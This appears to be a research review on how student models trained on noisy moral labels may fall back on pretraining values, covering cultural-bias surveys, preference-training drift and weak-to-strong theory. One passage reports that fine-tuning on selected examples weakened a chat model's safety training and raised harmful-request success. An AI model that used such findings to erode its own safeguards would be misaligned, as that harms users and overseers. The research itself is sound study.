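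Tam's sentence completions suggest that the default may also depend on how the items are written. The company with the unusual rater could describe the same resignation in the style of a staff handbook or a workers' forum post. A base model might continue the first with an employer's opinion and the second with an employee's. If so, the student would fall back on the values of whoever usually writes that kind of text, and the company could change the default by rewriting its items. Nobody appears to have tested this with noisy labels.

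A student that starts from a chat model, by contrast, begins with a strong left-leaning default on questionnaires, and labels that leave the question open may do little to change it. An experimenter could easily mistake this default, which comes from post-training, for fallback on pretraining values. Changing the pretraining corpus might then have little effect, and starting from the base model would be the better remedy.

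In open-ended writing, the chat model may instead default to balance. Tam found that the chat version of Llama gave balanced answers but still had an internal direction that separates Republican from Democratic text. She argues that post-training disconnected this direction from the output without removing it, so the neutrality could be fragile. If careless fine-tuning undid that neutrality, as in the earlier abortion example, the partisan answers that returned might come from both sides, since the base model had written from both perspectives.

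### Text, authors and voters

Web-majority values can differ from the views of most authors as well as from those of most voters. Suppose 600 of 1,000 adults think it is wrong to quit without notice, and 400 think it is acceptable. Fifty of the 600 publish ten posts each about it online, and 100 of the 400 publish three each. Quitting without notice is then wrong according to most adults and 500 of the 800 posts, but two thirds of the authors think it is acceptable.

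Ceron and colleagues measured the majority view in the text, counting each document once. A long policy report probably influences a model more than a short comment does, because the model learns from every word. The remark by Santurkar and colleagues about pools of writers concerns the majority view among authors, but a comparison with survey respondents can't show who wrote the text or how much each person contributed.

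Aldahoul and colleagues also compared their full set of models, most of them chat models, with voters on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. The median voter was near 0.30, to the right of the typical model on most issues. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were further left than the average strong Democrat, and those are minority views among American voters.

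A student could therefore move towards the majority in its pretraining text while moving away from the majority of voters. An opinion poll can show whether its answers are popular, but testing for fallback also requires counting how often each position on a disputed item appears in the corpus. Researchers can do this count for OLMo or Pythia. For a model with a private corpus, such as Llama, they have to infer the majority from similar public text or from the base model's unreliable answers.

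## Whose culture do base models reflect?

Chat models tend to answer international value surveys much as people in rich Western countries do. The few studies that compare base models with their chat versions find a much weaker Western lean before post-training, although researchers often blame the lean on English-heavy pretraining text. A student that starts from a base model may therefore have a weaker cultural default than its chat version's answers suggest.

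### Turning survey answers into a distance

Most of this research relies on the World Values Survey, in which representative samples of people in about 120 countries and territories answer the same questions about family, religion, work and politics. Some studies also use the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. Researchers give a model the surveys' multiple-choice questions and compare its answers with those from each country.

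Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compiled 2,556 questions from the two sources. For each question, let P be the model's probabilities for the answer options and Q the shares of a country's respondents who chose them. The similarity is

1 − √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)),

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL is the same divergence that appears in preference training. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose it. If we assume that everyone else chose democracy and use base-2 logarithms, the similarity is 0.55 for the United States and 0.22 for Russia. A country's overall score is the average over all questions.

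The other common method places models and countries on a map of values. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) uses ten survey questions on subjects such as trust, religion and abortion. A standard statistical technique condenses each country's average answers into two coordinates. The first runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance of diversity. The second runs from traditional to secular values. The researchers asked GPT-4o the questions in ten wordings, averaged its positions, and measured the straight-line distance from that average to each country. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

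Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the procedure and placed GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18). The average position of the GPT models in the earlier study was (3.35, 0.50), so the distance between the two is

√((3.66 − 3.35)² + (0.18 − 0.50)²) ≈ 0.45,

or about a ninth of the distance from GPT-4o to Jordan. A model can land next to Finland without giving typically Finnish answers, however, because many different sets of ten answers produce the same two coordinates.

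### Base models before and after post-training

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) followed one base model, Llama 3.1 70B, through the post-training stages that turn it into the chat model Tulu 3. Each prompt described a real survey respondent's age, country, religion and general outlook, and the model predicted that person's answer. The test covered 10,000 answers to six questions, from respondents in twelve countries. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real ones, so a score of 1 means the model reproduced the real spread of opinion.

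The base model scored 1.21 for the five Western countries and 1.22 for the other seven. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered the scores to 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others, and later training stages barely changed them. Post-training, rather than pretraining, made the model treat Nigerians or Indonesians as more alike than they are.

The base model predicted 50.3 percent of answers correctly, while always choosing the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6 percent. Its wide spread therefore doesn't prove that it understood these countries, and some of the variety was probably noise. The prompts also specified whom to imitate, so the experiment doesn't show which culture the model defaults to.

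Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested defaults more directly, but they measured favour towards countries, not cultural values. They gave seven base models and their chat versions short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, with log odds of −0.15. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training moved all three Western developers' models against China and three of the four Chinese developers' models towards it.

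Bladon and Bent describe six of the seven base models as near-neutral. They set aside the seventh, GLM 4, because its supposed base version may have had some instruction training. But the other six all leaned slightly against China, the strongest by odds of about 2 to 1, so they may share a mild lean from pretraining. The researchers also acknowledge that a base model could have preferences that forced-choice questions don't reveal.

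The most direct comparison on survey questions is an older paper, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), which used 245 questions that people in seven countries had answered. Answers from the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B agreed slightly more with Nigerians' answers than with Americans', while answers from every chat model built from them agreed more with Americans'. For Llama 2, agreement with Americans was 2.5 points lower than agreement with Nigerians before chat training and 3.5 points higher afterward.

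These results suggest that the two base models had no clear American lean and that post-training gave them one. They are weak evidence that base models have Nigerian values, because a model that answered at random would get the same result if Nigerians were more evenly divided than Americans on these questions. The American opinion polls have the same limitation.

Post-training can move models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared how far models put cultural norms ahead of personal preferences. It found that instruction tuning made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more accepting of personal preferences, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more inclined to follow the norm.

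### Which models did the early studies test?

The best-known findings of a Western lean don't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, sampled 1,000 answers from GPT to each question in the World Values Survey and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The further a nation was from the United States culturally, the less its answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations with a distance score. The researchers think the training text is the most likely cause. But they identify the model only as "GPT" in their results, so we can't count the results as evidence about a base model.

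Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, all of which had been through some post-training. Even the oldest, text-davinci-002, was a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. The researchers list English prompts, the training text and the developers' values as possible causes of the models' cultural lean.

Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic assistant, trained on human feedback and a written set of principles. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The amount of human-feedback training did not strongly affect whose opinions the model resembled. This could mean that the resemblance came from pretraining, but an earlier stage of post-training could also have produced it. In Ziaei's experiment, the first stage of post-training accounted for most of the change.

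### Does the language matter?

If a model gets its culture from pretraining text, a question in Arabic should bring out more of what Arabic speakers have written. The evidence is mixed. When Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the answers did not become most similar to those of speakers of these languages. But *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the prompt's language can significantly steer models towards the opinions of particular countries.

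The effect of prompt language varies by model. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compared models' answers with survey answers from Egypt and the United States. GPT-3.5 and AceGPT-Chat, a model developed for Arabic, matched each country better in its main language. Llama 2 Chat did better only in English, which the study attributes to its pretraining data. mT0-XXL, a multilingual model whose training text was more balanced between languages, matched Egyptians better in English and Americans better in Arabic.

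Even when a model's answers change with the language, the changes may not reflect real cultural differences. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that one model's moral judgements varied between languages without preserving the moral differences between countries. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which studied political neutrality, found no fixed political lean for each language.

Most of these results come from post-trained models. The base models in Bladon and Bent's experiment better isolate the effect of pretraining. All seven became somewhat more favourable to China when asked in Chinese, by 0.06 to 0.81 in log odds, but the average shift multiplied the odds by only about 1.4. Pretraining text in a language therefore does seem to give models a default national leaning, but a weak one.

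Models trained on more non-English text don't have an obviously different culture either. Bladon and Bent describe Qwen's base model as pretrained mainly on Chinese text, yet it was neutral on China. Nguyen and Ahmad tested twelve models, including four from Chinese developers, and all four fell in the self-expression half of the map, along with the Western ones. One of the four, Yi-6B, was only 0.08 from the average GPT position. AceGPT declined to answer so many questions that Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place it. They questioned these open models through a chat interface, though, so post-training could have made the models' answers more alike.

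How often a culture appears in pretraining data affects what a model can say about it. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, prompted OLMo-7B to write about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model produced more memorized, culture-specific items for cultures that were common in the data, and none for some rare ones. It also tended to mention extremely common items regardless of the culture. This looks much like fallback driven by frequency, but the study covered food and clothing, so it doesn't show that models fall back on moral values in the same way.

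More text in a language may not be enough to correct a cultural bias. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, studied why models working in Arabic prefer names and other terms associated with the West. Part of the problem came from Arabic terms that were very frequent in pretraining but had several meanings. Tokenization added to the problem, which got worse with larger Arabic vocabularies.

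### Do the answers show a culture at all?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a model's apparent culture may come from the format of the questions. They gave five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They then reversed the order of the options, or asked for the option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

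Khan and colleagues also revisited a finding that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Still, they say their work doesn't show cultural surveys of models to be "fundamentally invalid".

By contrast, an earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), found that large models were fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations of 8,000 questions in four languages. Base models were more consistent than chat models, which seems to suggest that they have stable values. But the measure compares probabilities, so a model that divided its probability evenly among the answers to every question would count as perfectly consistent. Base models were also about equally consistent on every topic, while people were less consistent on subjects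 like euthanasia. Indifference to the content of the questions would explain that pattern at least as well as firm convictions.

Nguyen and Ahmad come closest to answering Khan and colleagues. For each model and question, they compared the noise from rewording and repeated sampling with the spread between different models' average answers. The noise was larger in 49 of 117 cases. Changing the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan. Two sizes of Qwen 2.5 were 4.8 units apart, further than GPT-4o is from Jordan. Yet with a neutral prompt, all ten models the researchers could place were in the self-expression half of the map.

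These results are compatible, because the noise test measures whether models differ reliably from one another. If they all lean the same way, the differences between them will be small and noise will easily hide them. It is reasonable to believe that chat models lean towards self-expression values, but not that a particular model is closer to Finland than to Sweden. We don't even have good evidence of which half of the map base models belong in.

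### A student with raters in Jordan

Suppose a company hires raters in Jordan to judge what adult children owe their parents, and the labels contain many careless mistakes. The findings above suggest that a base-model student should learn the raters' view fairly quickly on the questions the labels cover, because it has only a weak default to overcome. A chat-model student should need more labels and give more Western answers on questions the labels don't cover.

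The odds from the China experiment allow a rough estimate of how many labels it takes to overcome a model's lean, although they concern disputes between countries, not duties to parents. If raters err on 40 percent of disputed items, the two-concept model needs about 9 labels on such items to overcome odds of 2 to 1, the strongest lean among the six base models, and about 36 to overcome the 18 to 1 odds of Qwen's chat version. Both numbers are small for a real dataset, so fallback is more likely on questions that the labels don't cover.

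Ryan and colleagues found something similar in a second experiment. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and used a reward model called Starling to score 181 countries as answers. Its ranking closely matched how Americans rate other countries in polls. The language model trained with Starling didn't adopt this ranking, and its own stayed close to those of other models built on the same base. The researchers conclude that a model keeps its base model's preferences on questions that preference training doesn't cover. They inferred the language models' rankings from how predictable each answer was, so the rankings may partly reflect how often a country's name appears in text.

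An experiment with fine-tuning on survey answers also gives the prediction some support. In *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025), training on World Values Survey data improved the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on cultural tasks, particularly for Arabic and Korean cultures, but made the chat version worse. At least some of the base model's gain came from giving fewer invalid answers rather than understanding the cultures better.

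In one of Ziaei's experiments, reinforcement learning on 50,000 real survey answers raised the accuracy of Qwen 3.5 9B only from 38.4 to 38.6 percent. Ziaei explains that people with the same description often answer differently, so the rewards gave the model no consistent direction and it stayed where it started. But supervised fine-tuning on answers from the same pool of respondents raised accuracy to 52.9 percent, so disagreement in the labels can't be the whole explanation, and the training method must have mattered too. The model had also been through post-training, so staying where it started would not mean falling back on pretraining alone.

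The prediction could fail if the student's pretraining data contains too little about Jordan. The two-concept model assumes that the raters' morality is already among the student's options, but the student may not have learned it if the data includes very little writing by people who share their views. The student could then treat the raters' sincere judgements as mistakes, even if its default is weak.

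## When does the student follow its labels instead?

Consistent labels can replace a base model's default positions early in fine-tuning. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) showed this with instruction data that nobody had chosen for its values. Students can also follow their labels too closely and copy the supervisor's errors. Whether a student adopts the labels' positions, copies their errors or falls back on pretraining depends on the kind of errors in the labels, the number of labels and the training method.

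### How quickly fine-tuning changes a model's stance

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, on example answers. The WildChat dataset supplied about 256,000 real conversations with GPT-3.5, and the Alpaca dataset supplied about 47,000 instructions and answers that a language model generated. At intervals during training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92 percent.

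The study measures drift magnitude, which is the change in the average probability of a stance between the start and end of a training stage. It also measures drift time, which is the share of the stage that passes before this probability comes close to its highest or lowest level.

Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Each model shifted toward the most common stance in its dataset. Among WildChat conversations on the test topics, 72.3 percent were neutral, mostly because GPT-3.5 had declined to take a side. In Alpaca, 67 percent of the examples on those topics were supportive.

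A drift time of 0.09 corresponds to about 69,000 conversations. The researchers saved the model only once every 64,000 conversations, so the change may have happened much sooner. Few of the conversations were about immigration, so it is hard to say how many relevant examples the model needed. Still, the result fits the low label counts in the two-concept model and the large political differences between base and chat models.

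The study is less informative about noisy labels, because each dataset had a dominant way of answering and the researchers did not add errors to either. A student trained on a rater's careless judgements would get a less consistent signal.

### Preference data and the value gap

After this first stage, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on two standard preference datasets, each with about 61,000 comparisons between answers, and compared three algorithms. PPO is the usual form of reinforcement learning with a reward model and a KL penalty. DPO and SimPO both learn directly from the comparisons, but SimPO doesn't use the old model, and it mostly stops adjusting once the preferred answer is ahead of the rejected one by a set margin.

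Preference training often changed the models less than the first stage did, but the paper understates some of the resulting drift by describing it as minimal to none. Its figures for UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, range from 0.00 to 0.27 across three topics. SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, and PPO raised it by 0.20. Both changes are larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that the paper cites as an effect of fine-tuning on Alpaca.

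Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to a small value gap, the difference in expressed values between the preferred and rejected answers. In most pairs from both datasets, the two answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. The Bayesian formula for preference training also predicts that such comparisons have little effect on values.

To test this explanation, the researchers widened the gap. A large Qwen model wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer was always the preferred one, and in the other version it was always the rejected one. These are the changes for the Llama-3-3B model that had first trained on WildChat:

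| Topic | Algorithm | Change in support when support was preferred | Change in opposition when opposition was preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | DPO | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Abortion | PPO | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Immigration | DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Immigration | PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Climate action | DPO | +0.44 | +0.57 |
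| Climate action | SimPO | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | PPO | +0.05 | +0.04 |

Comparisons with a large value gap can override a model's existing stance, but the effect depends heavily on the algorithm. With DPO, the same model could become strongly supportive of abortion or strongly opposed to it. SimPO made the model more supportive but hardly ever more opposed. PPO changed the model's stance little in either direction, probably because of its KL penalty, and a smaller penalty allowed larger changes.

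PPO changed models more when they had first trained on Alpaca. The paper lists increases in opposition of up to 0.54 for these models, but it gives exactly the same changes for a Llama model and a Qwen model, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the model already favours and only partly shifts it towards others. The results for Qwen-3-4B after training on WildChat fit this well, since support rose more than opposition on nine of the 11 topics. For Llama-3-3B, opposition rose more on six of the 11. Opposition may have had more room to grow, so these figures are compatible with the conclusion but offer it little support.

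The stances that remained after preference training came from WildChat or Alpaca. The study deliberately leaves out pretraining, so its results are evidence that models keep the values of the previous training stage, which may differ from those of web text.

The company with the unusual rater can make its comparisons more informative by widening the value gap between the two answers in each pair. If both answers say that quitting without notice is wrong and the rater chooses the politer one, the student won't learn that quitting without notice is acceptable, however many such pairs the company collects. To teach the student that, the answers need to disagree about whether quitting without notice is wrong.

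### Copying the supervisor

In the original weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues also found that students became more like their supervisors during training. When they trained reward models with a student much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points for the reward models and about 15 points on the language tasks. This isn't a usable method, because finding that moment requires correct labels.

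Larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit those errors. This is compatible with the decline in accuracy during training. A much larger student starts out further ahead of its supervisor, so it can lose some accuracy and still copy fewer errors than a smaller student.

An earlier experiment with prompts seems to show the opposite effect of model size. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models examples with reversed labels, so that a positive film review was labeled "negative". Small models largely kept to the usual meaning of the labels, while large models could follow the reversal. Instruction tuning made models rely more on the usual meaning.

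The kind of error probably explains the difference. Reversing every label is a simple rule that a capable model can work out from a few examples, but a small model's mistakes are much harder to predict. The rater's view of quitting without notice is closer to a simple rule. A larger student might therefore learn that view more easily than a smaller one, even while ignoring more of the rater's slips.

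Burns and colleagues also repeated their five-example prompts with labels from a weak supervisor. Three of the seven tasks came from ETHICS. Models did worse with these labels than with correct ones, so the labels influenced the answers. For the largest models, five weakly labelled examples worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, or better. The published figures are averages over all seven tasks, so we can't tell from them how much the labels influenced answers to moral questions.

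### The same error rate with different errors

Burns and colleagues also varied the pattern of errors while keeping the error rate the same. When the wrong labels were all on the longest texts, students quickly began to reproduce that pattern, whereas with random errors they often kept improving throughout training.

In a variation on their experiment with linear classifiers and science questions, they trained the student on labels that, like a human rater's, contained both systematic and random errors. They started with labels from a supervisor whose mistakes the student could reproduce, then reversed some of those labels at random. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the reversals, so it had apparently filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

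The company would want the same result from its own student, which should ignore the rater's mistakes and keep the rater's view of employment. That result is some of the best evidence against fallback. But these simple classifiers learned from about 13,000 labels, and a few dozen labels on employment might not be enough to teach the student the rater's view.

Students also copy the supervisor more when its answers are easy to predict. In an extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to each question as the opinion of the person asking, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Such copying is a failure if the supervisor is a poor judge of science, but it suggests a way to teach an unusual value. If the company describes the rater's principles in the prompt, the rater's verdicts should be easier to predict, and the student may be less likely to treat them as mistakes.

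### The confidence loss on disputed items

The confidence loss works against imitation. Its formula is

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, rounded prediction),

where CE is cross-entropy, a penalty for giving a low probability to the target. The rounded prediction is the student's current answer converted to 0 or 1. This is equivalent to training on one blended target, (1 − α) times the weak label plus α times the rounded prediction. For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training and then stays there.

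Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.6 that quitting without notice is wrong, and the rater has labelled it acceptable. Writing "wrong" as 1 and "acceptable" as 0, the label is 0 and the rounded prediction is 1. When α is 0.75, the target is

0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75.

Although the rater disagreed with the student, training makes the student more confident that quitting is wrong. On its own, this label can reverse the student's answer only while α is below 0.5, which is roughly the first 13 percent of training.

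The confidence loss would therefore strengthen fallback if the student still gave the conventional answer at the end of that period. If earlier labels had trained it to answer that quitting was acceptable, the same loss would help it keep the rater's view despite later labeling errors. Which of these happened would depend largely on how many employment items the student saw early on.

This calculation simplifies real training, where labels on similar items also change the student's answer. Burns and colleagues also set the cut-off for rounding so that exactly half of each batch counts as positive, rather than fixing it at 0.5. This suits their balanced datasets, but they note that the cut-off should be different for unbalanced data. For example, if the rater considers only a quarter of the items wrong, their setting would push the student to condemn more than a quarter.

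In the experiments, the confidence loss reduced the student's agreement with its supervisor mainly where the supervisor was wrong according to the answer key. In some of the most successful cases, the student matched the key more often than it matched the labels it had trained on. This result is impressive on science questions, but on moral questions, a student that fell back on the values of its pretraining data would produce the same result if the key followed the majority values on the web.

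### When a student can't fit the mistakes

An error can also be hard to learn because similar examples have correct labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) states this as a condition. It gives each example a set of neighbours, such as its paraphrases, and assumes that the student usually answers neighbours in the same way. If a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, a student that copied the mistake would usually also get those neighbours wrong. That would raise its error on the training labels, so training discourages it from copying the mistake.

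The condition involves a number c, called expansion. Take any sufficiently large group of correctly labelled examples that the student answers correctly. If the group makes up a share s of all the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must include more than a share cs of the mislabelled ones. Let a be the teacher's error rate and d the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher. For a student that always answers neighbours alike, and under some further conditions, the true error is at most

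d + a(1 − 3c/2).

When c = 0, this is the sum of the two error rates, which is true of any student. When c is above two thirds, the second term is negative, so the student must be closer to the correct answers than to the labels it trained on.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if it appeared less often. The student was a linear classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of the text. The student corrected its teacher on negative reviews, where the estimated c was 0.85 and the error fell from 11 percent for the teacher to 4 percent for the student. It did not do so on positive reviews, where the estimated c was only 0.50 and the error rose from 33 to 35 percent.

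Applied to moral labels, the same reasoning suggests that the rater's slip on the dog item should be easy to correct, because other items about harming animals are labelled correctly. The rater's view of quitting without notice should be harder to correct. If the student treats employment items as neighbours of one another, nearly all of them carry the rater's verdict, so the student can fit them without extra error.

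But the student might represent quitting without notice as similar to breaking a promise to a friend, which the rater marks as wrong. The labels on similar cases would then contradict the rater's sincere view of quitting, and the student would "correct" that view. So whether the student learns the rater's view depends partly on which situations it learned to treat as similar during pretraining. This is an inference from the theory, since Lang and colleagues didn't test moral judgements.

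Labels can also affect the student's answers to questions they don't cover. In the film-review experiment, the teacher didn't label reviews that contained neither word, yet the student misclassified only 16 percent of the negative ones and 29 percent of the positive ones. When similar examples are labelled, a gap in the labels doesn't automatically make the student fall back on its pretraining.

### When one group is rare

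The employment items are a small minority of the company's data, and the size of a minority can affect weak-to-strong training. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied this with two datasets. The teacher learns from correctly labelled data in which a minority group makes up a share l. It then labels new data for the student, where the same group's share is u.

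In their mathematical model, the student always beats the teacher if l and u are equal and the student has enough data. A mismatch between l and u reduces the gain. When the teacher and student represent the groups in completely different ways, the mismatch adds an error proportional to (u − l)². With l = 0.4 and u = 0.1, (u − l)² is 0.09, nine times as large as with u = 0.3. If the groups are also different enough from each other, the student fails to beat the teacher even with unlimited data.

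Experiments on images showed a similar pattern. In one dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land, and the exceptions are the minority group. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, students gained more as their data became more balanced. When the teacher had learned from data with few exceptions, balancing the students' data reduced the gain.

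This could matter if the company trains a small model on the rater's labels and uses it to label a larger dataset. Adding many more employment items at that stage may not teach the rater's view, because the small model may have seen too few of them to label them well. The comparison with images is imperfect because the employment items require a different moral standard from the rest, while a waterbird in front of a forest is still a waterbird.

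Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident, with a loss that tolerates some wrong labels. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the teacher's data was unbalanced and the student's was balanced, selecting confident examples tended to remove minority examples, and this helped on image tasks. With moral labels, the same selection might remove the employment items the student is still unsure about, and with them the evidence for the rater's view.

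### Staying near the prior and moving back to it

Pretraining values can persist because weak labels never displaced them, or they can return when new training undoes earlier fine-tuning. Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that both happen because language models are "elastic". They call the tendency to keep the pretraining distribution "resistance" and the tendency to return to it "rebound".

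They treat a language model as a compression program. A token that the model predicts with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode, so better predictions give shorter codes. A model of limited size can't compress all its data perfectly, so to keep the total length low, it should prioritize the largest dataset.

Ji and colleagues consider a huge pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset, and a tiny third dataset that arrives later. As the third dataset grows, the model compresses the first two less well. Compression of the alignment data worsens faster, by a factor proportional to the ratio of the first two datasets' sizes. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger, alignment would deteriorate thousands of times faster than pretraining. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches more under the same force.

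The theorem supports a weaker claim than the metaphor suggests. It shows that the model forgets its alignment faster than its pretraining, but not that it moves back towards pretraining, because the fit to both datasets gets worse. The argument also treats all the data as one pool, whereas developers train on datasets in sequence, and the latest one can have far more influence than its size suggests. WildChat is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, yet training on it quickly changed the models' stances. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, a limitation that Ji and colleagues note.

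One experiment tested resistance using three snapshots of a model saved during fine-tuning. It trained earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones, and later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones. Training later snapshots on earlier ones' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the earlier snapshots may have just written text that was easier to learn.

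To test rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews became negative faster and ended up more negative. The decline in positivity then slowed, which they interpret as a sign that the models had come close to their pretraining distribution. The results were similar when safe and unsafe answers replaced the reviews. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

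In these experiments, the second dataset taught the opposite of the first, so a model that wrote negative reviews afterwards was following its newest labels. The speed of the change may reflect elasticity, but the experiments don't test whether models fall back on their pretraining values when labels are noisy.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, provide a better test, because they fine-tuned chat models on harmless instruction data. They compared examples that produced large gradients, meaning that they called for large changes to the model's weights, with examples that produced moderate ones. They then measured how far each trained model was from the pretrained and chat versions:

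| Chat model | Training examples | KL divergence, pretrained version | KL divergence, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on examples with large gradients left both models closer to their pretrained versions and further from their chat versions. It also weakened Qwen's safety training, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 2.1 to 18.4 percent. The return was only partial, since Llama remained much closer to its chat version than to its pretrained version. The large gradients had a modest tendency to point back towards the pretrained weights in the final layer and none in the middle layers.

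The examples with large gradients were often tasks with short answers, such as classification, where a chat model would normally write much more. Moral labels are usually short too, so training a chat model to reply only "wrong" or "acceptable" could move it towards pretraining even if every label were correct. Random errors might make this worse, because a wrong label on an item the model is sure about usually produces a large gradient. Bach and colleagues didn't vary the error rate, so the effect of random errors is a guess.

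*Value Drifts* also contains a possible sign of rebound. On all three topics and with all three algorithms, training on UltraFeedback made neutral answers less common, by 0.05 to 0.24. If training on WildChat had first made those models more neutral, as it did the Llama model on immigration, this could be a partial return to the base model. But UltraFeedback may simply favour answers that take a position.

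Rebound is mainly a risk for students that start from chat models. More or better labels should help a base model that has stayed near its prior. For a chat model that is losing its earlier training, more labels of the same kind could increase the damage, so filtering the examples or training for less time may work better.

The conditions below can also occur together, and no experiment has compared all of them on the same moral labels.

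| Condition | Outcome it favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors, few labels on disputed items | Fallback on pretraining values | Inference from the two-concept model |
| Random errors, many labels | The rater's intended view without the slips | Burns and colleagues, using simple classifiers |
| Systematic errors, few labels | Imitation if similar items carry the same error, correction if they don't | Inference from Lang and colleagues |
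| Systematic errors, many labels | Imitation of the supervisor, including its errors | Burns and colleagues |
| Preference data with a small value gap | Mostly the values from the previous training stage | Bhatia and colleagues |
| Preference data with a large value gap | The values in the preferred answers, most reliably with DPO | Bhatia and colleagues |
| Confidence loss | Whichever answer the student favours after early training | Inference from the formula |
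| Short-answer training of a chat model | A partial return towards pretraining | Bach and colleagues |

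## Is a gain over the supervisor just agreement with the majority?

A student can score higher than its supervisor while abandoning the value the supervisor was trying to teach, even if the answer key is correct. The usual moral benchmarks are unlikely to reveal this, because their answer keys largely record majority opinion. But agreeing with the majority can be an improvement, since on most everyday questions a careless rater and the majority are trying to apply the same value, and the majority makes fewer mistakes.

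### A thousand test items

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, of which 150 are disputed (all figures in this example are invented). The rater applies the intended value carelessly and gets 75 percent of the items right, whether disputed or not. The student gives the web-majority answer 95 percent of the time. A ceiling model trained on correct labels gets 95 percent right.

On the 850 undisputed items, the majority's answer is also the intended one, so the student gets 807.5 right on average. On the 150 disputed items, the student is right only when it disagrees with the majority, which adds 7.5. Its total is 815 out of 1,000, or 81.5 percent.

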